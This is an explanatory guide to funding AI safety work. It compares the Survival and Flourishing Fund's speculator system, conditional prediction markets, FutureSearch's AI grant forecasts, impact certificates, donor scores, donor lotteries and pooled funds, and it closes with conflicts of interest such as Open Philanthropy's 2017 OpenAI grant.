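Speculators gain or lose budget depending on what the next round's recommenders think of their grants. In the fund's own example, Alice has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. The recommenders' curves imply that this grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done at the value of the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the speculators' budgets, which in this example comes to $3 for each dollar of value measured this way. Alice's new budget is:

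$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

At that rate, her budget would grow even if the recommenders valued her dollars at only 40% of the round's best dollar, because she breaks even at a third. A larger budget may therefore mean only that Tallinn is expanding the programme. Comparing speculators in the same round is a better way to judge who chose well.

Alice gets feedback within months instead of waiting years for results, which makes it practical to adjust budgets often. But her budget grows when she predicts the opinions of a panel whose members she doesn't know yet. If the panel shares her blind spots, her budget will grow despite them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, so it has no routine way to catch such mistakes.

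### What recommenders say is wrong with it

Mowshowitz was short of time in his later rounds. A recommender in the 2021 round also complained of having too little time to allocate $9.6 million, even after several meetings of several hours each and many more hours of reading.

That recommender also thought the curves rewarded applicants for asking for more. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 8, and the money runs out when the best remaining use is worth 4. If the value of each additional dollar falls to zero in a straight line, an applicant who can use $100,000 gets $50,000. If the same applicant makes a plausible case for using $200,000, the recommender draws a longer line and the grant doubles to $100,000, even though the first dollar is worth no more than before. Recommenders can bend the line to correct for this, but in 2021 they apparently didn't do so enough.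 Organizations then feel pressure to spend what they receive, because unspent money makes the next large request harder to justify. The process may therefore push small groups to expand when they would do better work if they stayed small.

The same recommender warned that applicants did better if they had a familiar type of plan, knew insiders and avoided anything that made people uncomfortable. The process allows one enthusiastic recommender to get a strange project funded, but a recommender with too little time may never look at it closely enough to become enthusiastic. The fund gives feedback only to applicants it recommends, so rejected applicants can't easily learn from the experience.

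In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to reach some neglected work by adding themed rounds. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says these are for initiatives that earlier rounds may not have supported. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, reports that each theme has its own expert recommenders and $2–4 million. Experts may recognise good work that a general panel would miss, but applicants still need a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration in any round.

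## Forecasts, prediction markets and retroactive funding

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators get larger budgets if a later panel values their grants. Other schemes also use predictions or past results to direct money, so donors don't have to judge every project themselves.

Forecasters, or markets in which people bet on the outcome, can estimate a project's chance of success with and without a grant. Retroactive funding pays for results a project has already achieved, which gives investors a reason to back good projects early. Donor scoring gives more weight to donors whose past choices later looked good.

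| Mechanism | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Forecast or conditional market | People can check the outcome, and the estimate captures what the money changes |
| Retroactive funding | A later buyer will pay enough, and investors can predict what it will value |
| Donor scoring | The later judgements are sound, and donors who chose well before will do so again |

### Success "if funded"

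In a conditional prediction market, bets count only if a stated event happens. For example, traders might buy a contract that pays $1 if Harbor Evals gets a grant and a regulator then adopts its tests. If Harbor gets no grant, the market returns everyone's money. A price of 52 cents means traders see a 52% chance that the regulator will adopt the tests if Harbor gets the grant. A second market can estimate the chance of adoption without the grant.

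The difference between a project's predicted chance of success with a grant and without one, as priced by a prediction market, isn't necessarily the effect of the grant. Dynomight (2022) explains in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that these prices show how often funding and success go together, which may be because funders choose good projects.

Suppose traders think Harbor's team is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong team has a 60% chance of success with the grant and 50% without it. A weak team has 20% with it and 10% without. The grant adds 10 percentage points either way. But the fund investigates before it decides, and it pays 80% of strong teams and 20% of weak ones. So if Harbor gets the grant, there is an 80% chance that its team is strong:

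Success if funded: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

Success if refused: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The gap is 34 points, but the money accounts for only 10 of them. The better the fund is at choosing, the more the gap overstates the effect of its money.

AI forecasters can mislead donors in the same way. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports Claude Opus 5's forecasts of a disaster in which AI causes more than $1 billion in damage. The probability was 62% if the US passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI in 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The explanation given for the higher figure was that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, not that the pause would cause a disaster.

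### Deciding some grants at random

The most reliable fix is to make some of the decisions at random, because the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on Harbor's team. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the fund cancels all the bets and decides however it likes, using the prices if it wants. On 20, it flips a coin to decide whether to pay, and the bets count.

In a cheaper version, the fund refuses a random 5% of the grants it was about to make, and bets conditional on refusal count only in those cases. The prices conditional on funding and on refusal then both apply to projects that the fund liked.

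| How the fund decides | Success if funded | Success if refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It investigates and picks | 52% | 18% | 34 points |
| It flips a coin | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| It investigates, then refuses 5% of its picks at random | 52% | 42% | 10 points |

With the die, each bet on Harbor would count only one time in 40, so few traders would spend a day studying Harbor. The fund could raise the stakes to compensate, but it would still have to fund some projects it considers poor and reject some it considers excellent, which is hard to explain to an applicant.

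Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using such markets to make decisions, thinks the problem is easier to avoid. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set prices but before someone makes the decision. He would announce the timing of the decision just before it happens and let people with the decision maker's information trade too. In the Harbor example, the fund's investigator would trade on what she had found, so traders would learn nothing new from the fund's decision. That should work in principle, but grantmakers would have to bet on their own applicants.

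The two also disagree about whether a market can at least rank projects correctly. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the other market. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for it now. Someone who pays 90 cents makes 10 cents if B always lands heads, and gets the money back if it always lands tails, because B's market is then cancelled.

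Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed B's nature a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders had bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but the final prices were right. A fund that read such a market too early would favour a gamble over a slightly better project with predictable results. Dynomight replied that if a market might close at any moment, its prices could be wrong at the close too. Hanson proposes running a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

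### FutureSearch's test on 18 proposals

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, tried to estimate the effect of donations without a market. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals that it considered open on July 31, 2026. For each proposal, FutureSearch had its forecaster consider a donation of nothing, part of the sum requested, or all of it. It used uptake as a proxy for impact, asking the forecaster whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take "a costly action, documented in public records" that relied on the project's new work.

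FutureSearch then wrote a specific version for each proposal. ControlAI, for example, succeeds if its public campaign statements list 250 sitting members of the European Parliament or of G7 legislatures outside the US.

The forecaster was told to imagine advising someone about to decide, and to count how other funders would react. The $0 forecast therefore allows for other donors stepping in, and the higher ones for a public gift attracting more money. FutureSearch admits that it has no general solution to the problem of cause and effect. It says its method works when one person supplies the relevant facts and will soon make a decision that can't easily be reversed. Grants usually fit, but FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* reports that the published run included no facts about the donor. An anonymous donor, for instance, shouldn't expect the boost from publicity.

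This table shows eight of the 18 proposals. Its last three columns come from dividing each gain by the sum requested and ranking the results.

| Proposal | Sum requested | Chance at $0 / part / all | Gain per $100,000 | Place by total gain | Place by gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16 / 20 / 26% | 20.0 points | 12th (tied) | 1st |
| Abram Demski's research | $144,000 | 22 / 28 / 33% | 7.6 | 11th | 2nd |
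| Thane Ruthenis's research | $200,000 | 21 / 29 / 34% | 6.5 | 9th (tied) | 3rd |
| Token taxes, a policy memo | $370,000 | 41 / 52 / 62% | 5.7 | 4th | 4th |
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 39 / 54 / 70% | 3.1 | 1st | 6th |
| Evitable, a campaign group | $1,490,000 | 57 / 71 / 83% | 1.7 | 2nd | 13th |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46 / 47 / 49% | 0.5 | 17th (tied) | 17th |
| Forethought | $2,900,000 | 12 / 15 / 21% | 0.3 | 14th (tied) | 18th |

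The order changes a lot because the sums differ so much. Averages also hide that early money usually has more effect per dollar. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points, and the next $750,000 adds only 16.

A donor with exactly $50,000 can compare four proposals without doing the division, because FutureSearch tested that sum for each. The money would add 10 points for AI Safety Camp, 8 for Ruthenis, 6 for Demski, and 1 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

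### Why these gains don't make a ranking

A ten-point gain for AI Safety Camp means a better chance that recognised outsiders adopt two of its projects' outputs, while the same gain for ControlAI means a better chance of 250 signatures. To compare them, a donor has to decide how much each outcome is worth, which the forecasts don't measure. On the average figures, ControlAI is the better choice if she values the signatures at more than about 6.5 times the two adopted outputs (20 ÷ 3.1).

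The estimated gains also depend on the threshold FutureSearch chose for success. It estimated that ControlAI already had 120 to 130 qualifying signatures, so it would need about four more a month to reach 250. If the target had been 150, ControlAI would probably have reached it anyway, and the donation would have appeared to make almost no difference. The Tarbell Center has a 78% chance of success with no donation because its target is only two citations in official proceedings. A donor would learn more from a count than from a pass or fail. FutureSearch gives a count for ControlAI, estimating that $250,000 would bring in 25 to 45 extra signatures, or one for every $5,600 to $10,000.

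Some of the outcomes leave out most of what a project is for. AI Safety Camp trains new researchers, but FutureSearch excluded hiring from its definition of success. The AI Futures Project gets no credit for future citations of *AI 2027*, because the report came out before August 2026.

Timaeus scored badly for a different reason. The forecaster found that its request dated from 2024, before it merged into the well-funded Resolution, so FutureSearch's check for open proposals missed at least one outdated request. The three-point gain is a reasonable estimate of what another donation would do, but not a criticism of Timaeus's research.

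FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to another AI agent, Claude Code, with the same instructions. Claude's no-donation estimate was close to FutureSearch's for Transluce (25% against 21%) but much higher for ControlAI (55% against 39%) and the GPAI Policy Lab (28% against 11%). The 17-point gap for the policy lab was larger than the 16 points that a $2.47 million donation was expected to add. FutureSearch thought Claude had accepted ControlAI's own count of supporters too readily, but Claude also found that the policy lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, which FutureSearch's forecaster had missed.

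Nobody will be able to check most of the gains even in 2028. If a donor gives ControlAI $1 million and it gets 250 signatures, she won't know whether it would have got them without her money. *Forecasting the way I think about it* makes a similar objection to any forecast that tries to isolate the effect of one policy. FutureSearch says its forecaster beats standard AI agents on thousands of other questions. That is some evidence that it predicts events well, but predicting the difference between two possible futures is harder. The company also has an interest in the result, as the employee who presented the test disclosed.

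The test is still good value as a first filter. All 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 a proposal, and the forecaster read an average of 39 pages for each one. For someone about to donate to Timaeus, learning that it no longer needs the money is worth far more than $3.

### How an impact certificate works

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project. Suppose an AI safety organization needs $40,000 for a new set of tests. An investor provides the money and gets the certificate. If the tests turn out well, a charitable funder buys the certificate from her; otherwise, she loses her money. The funder pays only for success, and the risk falls on the investor, who may know the organization better than the funder does.

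The funder has to pay enough for successful projects to cover investors' losses on failed ones. If the investor puts the chance of success at 30%, she breaks even only if the funder would pay about $133,000 for good tests ($40,000 ÷ 0.3). If the funder only refunded the cost of successful projects, she would get back $12,000 of her $40,000 on average. So retroactive funding saves money overall only if investors choose projects better than the funder would have.

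Since the final buyer would have to judge success by a proxy, investors would look for projects that score well on that proxy. They would also have little reason to avoid a project that might do great harm, because they can lose only what they invest.

### What the certificate rounds paid

Manifund and Astral Codex Ten first tested retroactive funding in 2023 with forecasting projects, few of which had much to do with AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Five judges valued the results six months later, and their median valuations totaled $21,125. At those values, only one project would have made its investors money. Alexander and Chen raised their offers for two others they liked, which brought the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three.

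The one clear winner was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought the entire stake in it for $300 and received $7,500. The teacher had asked for too little and kept no stake, so he got none of the profit.

Investors were poor at predicting what the judges would want. They gave the most money, $8,000, to a project the judges saw little need for, which subsidised bets on an existing prediction market. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style site built on prediction markets. Its creator had valued it at $20,000, and he paid for it himself. The judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the round. An ordinary grantmaker could have offered him less than $20,000.

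The judges disagreed too. One valued an unfinished scheme for funding Indian journalism at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let its backers take the $1,000 or wait for a later valuation of up to $10,000. Certificates are supposed to spare funders from guessing about the future, but the judges still had to guess how this project would turn out. Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10.

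The later rounds had trouble finding investors:

| Round | Projects | Invested at the start | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | 18 | $33,220 | about $31,000 |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | 12 | no figure | $16,000 |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | 12 | about $50,000 | no figure |

The best projects in the Manifold Community Fund, which supported work on a prediction market site, had received no investment. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. The 2024 market consisted of projects that Alexander had not chosen for a direct grant, so investors faced adverse selection. Manifund recruited 24 people to invest $500 each of a donor's money, and the donor added $5,000 to one person's budget. This money may have made up a third of the total invested.

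Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists the first year of AI Safety Tokyo among the projects that raised enough. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, had agreed to consider buying successful projects a year later. They promised to value each as if it were a new proposal certain to succeed, which is roughly the price investors need to cover their losses on failed projects. None of the funders seems to have published what it paid, if anything.

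In 2024 Manifund wrote that it was "less excited by impact certs than before" and hadn't found a case where they led to better funding decisions. Manifund still runs its regranting programme, and Astral Codex Ten still makes ordinary grants, funding 42 of 654 applications in 2025. Neither seems to have opened another certificate market since 2024.

### GiveWiki's donor scores

GiveWiki, formerly called Impact Markets, tried to reward donors' good judgement with a score rather than money. Its evaluators gave projects credits for past work, and donors earned a higher score if their gifts to those projects had been large or early. Each project then got a support score based on how much it had received, how early, and from whom. If a donor was the first to support one project and the evaluators later rated its work highly, her next gift to another project would raise that project's support score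 more than the same gift from someone with no record.

In its third round, in late 2023, GiveWiki gave the most credits to FAR.AI (1,768), followed by AI Safety Events (1,457). FAR.AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international cooperation, tied for first on support, at 213. AI Safety Events didn't make the top recommendations because GiveWiki had too little data on who had donated to it.

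The credits were based on little evidence. GiveWiki had asked its evaluators to score individual papers, events and videos, but only two of these got more than two evaluations. It used credits for whole projects instead, which ignored what each project had cost. The final scores were also very close, and 22 projects scored between 186 and 213.

Most of the donation data came from public records of large funders such as Open Philanthropy. Only 36 of the 220 donors had supplied their own. GiveWiki acknowledged that its top three mainly reflected what professional grantmakers in effective altruism liked. It suggested that donors who wanted less conventional options consider groups such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, which scored 209 with less help from those funders. The scores also didn't account for funding gaps, so a donor could easily have copied a large fund and given to a project that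 no longer needed her money.

More than 50 donors with a combined budget of over $700,000 had said they wanted to follow the recommendations. GiveWiki doesn't seem to have published another round since, and it is unclear whether the platform is still active.

### grantmaking.ai

Both GiveWiki and FutureSearch had trouble finding out who still needed money. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) announced a public database meant to fix this. The site builds a profile of each AI safety group or researcher from public sources. The group or researcher can then take over the profile and add how long their money will last, how much they want to raise, and where else they have applied. Experienced reviewers publish their top picks with reasons, and other users can comment or endorse.

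The site's first test was a $1 million round offering grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with decisions due by July 28, 2026. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists the reviewers as Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, the judge who valued the Indian journalism scheme at $50,000. Anton Makiievskyi, who had supplied the $500 budgets for the 2024 certificate market, paid for the round. The organisers set aside $100,000 of it for the best commenters to grant as they chose. This resembles GiveWiki's idea, except that people earn influence by explaining their judgements rather than by donating to the right projects.

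Most of each application is public, and grantees must post quarterly updates. If they do, outsiders can compare what the reviewers expected with what happened, which few AI safety funds allow. Brooks hopes to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round goes well.

He also concedes that poor reviews could lead donors to fund harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt applicants, and that the site could become a popularity contest. The organisers considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for the first round, so when reviewers agree, a donor can't tell whether they judged the project independently.

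## Donor lotteries and pooled funds

Evaluating an organization carefully takes about as long for a $5,000 gift as for a $100,000 one, because the donor has to read its work, ask about its budget and talk to people who know it in either case. If her time is valued at $100 an hour, 50 hours of this costs $5,000, which is as much as the smaller gift and 5% of the larger one.

Donor lotteries and pooled funds both combine small gifts so that only one person or team has to do the research. A lottery picks that person at random from the donors, while a pooled fund relies on specialists.

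### How a donor lottery works

Suppose twenty donors put in $5,000 each. The organiser draws one of them, and the winner decides where the whole $100,000 goes. A donor who pays *d* into a pot of *P* wins with probability *d*/*P*, so the sum she can expect to direct is the sum she put in:

(*d*/*P*) × *P* = *d*

| | Twenty separate gifts | One lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Money for charity | $100,000 | $100,000 |
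| Sum each donor expects to direct | $5,000 | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 |
| Research, at 50 hours per decision | 1,000 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost of research at $100 an hour | $100,000 | $5,000 |

Few people would spend 50 hours deciding where to give $5,000. They are more likely to spend an evening on it and choose a charity they already know, so for them the main benefit of the lottery is a better decision.

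The lottery can go ahead even if donors don't fill the pot, because a guarantor covers the rest and wins if an unsold number is drawn. Giving What We Can (2022) had a guarantor who could stake up to $2.6 million. One reader worried that a winner would mostly be directing money the guarantor would have given away carefully anyway. But the guarantor also directs the donors' money when an unsold number wins, so on average the guarantor directs as much as they would have without the lottery.

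### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on a large sum doing about as much good per dollar as a small one. Neel Nanda, who defended lotteries in the comments on AnonymousEAForumAccount's *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (2025), thought this was true for him. He reasoned that with ten times the money he could multiply all his donations by ten, so a 10% chance of that sum was as good as his actual budget, for a tenth of the effort.

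It isn't true for everyone. Suppose a donor knows a researcher who needs exactly $5,000 for computing and can't get it elsewhere. She values that grant at 10 units per dollar, and thinks the best she could find for any further money is worth 6. Paying the researcher does 50,000 units of good. Entering the lottery does less, on average:

0.05 × (5,000 × 10 + 95,000 × 6) = 31,000 units

In the discussion of *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, one supporter of lotteries made an exception for people with an unusual idea that nobody else would fund. He wanted them to pay for it themselves.

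The donor also has to care more about expected impact than about having a say. Someone who entered every year for twenty years, with a 5% chance of winning each time, would have a 36% chance of never choosing where the money goes, though charities would still receive it each year. She would also have to explain this to friends who ask where she gives, and some would think she had gambled her donation away.

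Finally, the winner has to use the pot well. AnonymousEAForumAccount doubted that a randomly chosen effective altruist could make better grants than an EA Funds manager after one 40-hour week of research. About 500 hours might be enough, but that is a lot of work for a pot of $100,000 to $200,000. Nanda answered that a winner can simply give the pot to a fund. AnonymousEAForumAccount accepted this but worried that winners would overrate their own judgement, and knew of no winner who had deferred to a fund. Winners may also feel that handing over the pot wastes their luck. A donor can settle this for herself before entering, because she only needs to predict what she would do with the pot.

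Critics also worry that donors who lose the lottery get no practice evaluating charities, since nineteen of the twenty have no reason to study them that year. This matters most for people who will have much more to give later, such as AI company staff waiting to sell their shares. Lotteries also fund a narrower range of charities, since past winners have typically chosen one to four recipients, whereas twenty donors might have supported a dozen. Defenders reply that most small donors choose well-known charities anyway. They add that several winners studying in depth could cover more ground than many people skimming, though nobody has tested which effect is larger.

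### What the winners did

Carl Shulman described donor lotteries in 2016, and he and Paul Christiano ran the first one in January 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*. Christiano's *Donor lottery details* (2017) lists 18 donors who each put in between $100 and $5,050, for a total of $45,650. He assigned each donor a range of numbers proportional to their contribution, then used a random number published by a US government service at a set time to pick the winner. Organising the lottery took him three or four hours.

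Timothy Telleen-Lawton won a donor lottery in which he had an 11% chance. In *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), he wrote that he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among familiar groups if he had been donating only his own $5,000 or so. With nine times as much, he looked for projects that would act differently because of his money. He gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which he estimated let it hire its first full-time employee at least eight months earlier than it otherwise would have. The other $23,500 went to a group that forecast the spread of Covid-19. The search took more than three years, and he thought he had lost at least $5,000 by not investing the money properly in the meantime.

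Adam Gleave won the 2017 donor lottery, which had a $100,000 pot, and spent about 45 hours deciding where to give the money. He wrote his *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) mainly for other donors, because several of the organizations he chose still needed money. One of his grants went to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which doesn't work on AI.

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won the $500,000 pot in January 2019. He explains in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020) that he had expected to fund work on the far future, which includes AI safety, but found that large donors knew the field better than he did. He considered giving to the Long-Term Future Fund but found its grants just as hard to judge. So he gave $165,000 to European and Asian affiliates of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, and then turned to Covid-19. Nearly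 two years after the draw, he had not seriously begun choosing the last grants. He was right to notice the limits of his knowledge, but his case supports the objection that a lottery may pick someone who can't judge the field.

Little of the money with a known destination seems to have reached AI safety organizations. None of the $213,500 in these grants by Telleen-Lawton and Rheingans-Yoo did, although the Czech group later helped run an AI safety summer school. The next $500,000 winner was more interested in the long-term future, and asked for advice in Patrick's *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?*. According to AnonymousEAForumAccount, no winner of a lottery after Rheingans-Yoo's has published a report on their grants. Larks replied that private research still improves a winner's decision. That is true, but outsiders can't check whether it did if the research stays private.

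Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. The pots listed in Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* total $7.42 million, so the guarantor probably won the rest. The largest pots, in 2022 and 2023, were $2 million each. The next was only $100,000, and Giving What We Can was looking for new backers to make it bigger again.

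In Giving What We Can's last donor lottery, drawn in January 2025, 21 donors put in $108,577.65 towards a $200,000 pot. Together they had about a 54% chance of winning, and one of them, who remained anonymous, won. Giving What We Can then stopped running lotteries to concentrate on its giving pledge. It discussed a handover with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but nobody seems to have run a public donor lottery since.

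### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from many donors and lets specialists choose the grants. EA Funds argues that donors who search alone mostly find organizations with good publicity, which are often those that need more money least. A fund receives thousands of applications, can coordinate with other funders, and has staff to check and pay grantees. EA Funds concedes that some well-connected donors can do better than a fund.

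AnonymousEAForumAccount preferred funds to donor lotteries because funds choose managers for their skill and keep them for years, while each lottery puts a new beginner in charge of the money. The argument is strong, but it depends on the managers staying.

### From the Long-Term Future Fund to its successor

When the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, few others made AI safety grants. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes grants of $23,000 for someone to spend a year improving their technical skills, $10,000 for a note-taking program and $60,000 to place a staff member in government. The fund's average grant over its life was about $43,000. It relied mostly on people who worked on grants part-time and spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations.

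Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, defended that model when he closed it in August 2026. He thought full-time grantmakers spend too little time on the work itself to form deep views about it, and so may miss promising ideas that others overlook. He and his colleagues had other work that felt more valuable, and he disliked the legal limits on unusual grants. Other funders had by then set up large programmes for the kinds of grants his fund used to make.

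The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced it, is instead building a full-time team. EA Funds gives most of the credit for the recent growth of its Animal Welfare Fund to a full-time leader and the team she hired, and wants to repeat that. It appointed Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and began hiring a second full-time grantmaker. The fund's grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, and EA Funds doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million.

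These views conflict less than they seem. Parikh agreed that full-time staff are better at processing many small applications, which is most of what the new fund will do. A donor who mainly valued the old managers' judgement can give to the ARM Fund or Lightcone Commons instead, where some of them still make grants part-time.

Lightcone Commons is a new platform from Oliver Habryka that uses the S-process. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This makes it harder for one funder to hold back and let the others pay. The first round is expected to distribute $15–25 million, including money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The platform normally charges 3%, plus 2% for the evaluators.

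The Long-Term Future Fund's managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining balance for existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The new fund received about $0.9 million, which EA Funds rounds to $1 million. That would last about six weeks at the old fund's rate of spending in 2022 and early 2023.

A new pooled fund also has to raise a lot of money before its research becomes cheap for each donor. Two grantmakers who together cost $200,000 a year add 20% to the cost of giving away $1 million, but only 2% to the cost of giving away $10 million.

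### Funds with a minimum

Several of the larger options are closed to small donors. For example, Mowshowitz's 2025 list gives a $250,000 minimum for joining a Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

| Option | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Donors of any size |
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Anyone |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | Donors giving over $100,000 |
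| A Survival and Flourishing Fund round, as a funder | From $250,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's partnerships | Over $250,000 a year |
| Longview's full advising service | Over $1 million a year |

Longview Philanthropy had six AI grantmakers at the start of 2026, but its public fund has closed, so a donor with $1,000 can no longer give through them.

### Choosing with $1,000, $50,000 or $5 million

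The choice depends on the size of the gift, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 hours of research, by a donor or a lottery winner, makes money do 20% more good than a quick choice would. A fund's specialists achieve the same improvement but cost 5% of the gift, so the net gain is 14%. The table gives the gain over a quick choice, after subtracting the cost of research at $100 an hour.

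| Gift | Own research | Lottery with a $100,000 pot | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$4,800 | +$150 | +$140 |
| $50,000 | +$5,000 | +$7,500 | +$7,000 |
| $5 million | +$995,000 | pot too small | +$700,000 |

The lottery and the fund give almost the same result because the winner's research costs 5% of the pot, the same as the fund's fee. If an amateur's 50 hours of research add only 10%, the fund is best for all three donors. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the donor can judge AI safety work nearly as well as a specialist.

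For a donor with $1,000, a pooled fund is usually the sensible choice, unless they know of a small project that others have missed. The Transformative AI Fund is the obvious candidate for early-stage AI work, though it has no track record yet. Founders Pledge's fund has a track record, but it also covers other catastrophic risks.

A donor with $50,000 has enough to justify some research, but she doesn't need to repeat everything other funders have done. Rheingans-Yoo suggested looking for one thing those funders have got wrong. If she has good reason to think an organization's new director is much better than they realize, its next project is probably worth funding, even if she relies on their judgment for the rest. He thought this would work only while such donors supplied a small share of the money, perhaps 20%, because someone still has to assess the whole organization. Three donors with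 $50,000 each could also draw lots for $150,000, which would let the winner use Longview's private fund. They would have to arrange the legal side themselves, as Christiano did by paying the first prize from his own donor-advised fund.

A donor with $5 million can pay for far more than 50 hours of research. A full year (2,000 hours) would cost $200,000, which is less than a 5% fee on the gift. She could also join a Survival and Flourishing Fund round or use Longview's advisers, and compare their recommendations with her own researcher's. But she would have to watch for diminishing returns. Her gift is five times the Transformative AI Fund's starting budget, and a fund that mostly makes grants below $150,000 would need dozens of good new projects to spend it well.

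## Conflicts of interest among evaluators

The fund managers, advisers and reviewers that donors rely on may have ties to the groups they recommend. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. If a fund manager shares a house with the director of an organization that applies for a grant, she has a conflict even if she would make the same decision about a stranger's application. Tufts University's *Conflict of Interest*, a policy for researchers, states that a competing interest is enough to create a conflict, even if nobody has behaved badly.

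Harbor's application could put the manager in any of these positions:

| Kind of tie | Example | How it could bend her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | She lives with Harbor's director | She believes Harbor's promises too readily, or dreads saying no |
| Shared employer or funder | One rich donor pays for both her fund and Harbor | Criticising Harbor might embarrass the donor |
| Financial stake | She owns shares in a company whose models Harbor tests | A damaging report from Harbor would cost her money |
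| Research school | She built her career on the method Harbor uses | If Harbor's work fails, hers looks less valuable |

Loyalty to a school of thought is the hardest of these conflicts to recognise. Campos and Schiff describe people in AI safety who want to use language models to automate safety research, and others who expect this to fail and want a pause until someone solves the technical problem. Those who favour automation also tend to like the safety strategies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A grantmaker who rejects a proposal because she thinks its approach is wrong does not have a conflict of interest unless her own standing depends on being right, and she may not notice when it starts to.

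### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. The page also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

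Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few groups that were trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers, because it thought such groups would greatly affect whether safety research was respected. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for safety research and for analysis of future policy problems.

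The ties may have affected the advice Open Philanthropy received as well as Karnofsky's own opinion. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two groups that best fitted its criteria, based largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It also consulted its advisers about the grant. The page doesn't mention anyone stepping aside, and it describes the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help communication. The advisers were right that OpenAI would matter, but a reader can't tell whether experts without these ties would have supported a grant on these terms.

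Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, treated Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI as the price of a board seat. A commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy simply wanted to spend that much on AI and that no other group could absorb it. Hoffman replied that he could believe this only if he disbelieved the grant page, which gave the partnership with OpenAI as the main reason for the grant.

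Critics still say the grant sped up AI, while defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. According to Campos and Schiff, defenders also argue that it may have given Open Philanthropy more say in OpenAI's approach to safety. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant said OpenAI's Sam Altman offered the board seat quite casually and didn't mind if Open Philanthropy declined. If that is accurate, the grant probably did little to speed up AI, but Open Philanthropy may have paid more than it needed to.

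Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether it did. A commenter in the same discussion noted that it is hard to show what any one board member changed, and wasn't sure what anyone could legally share.

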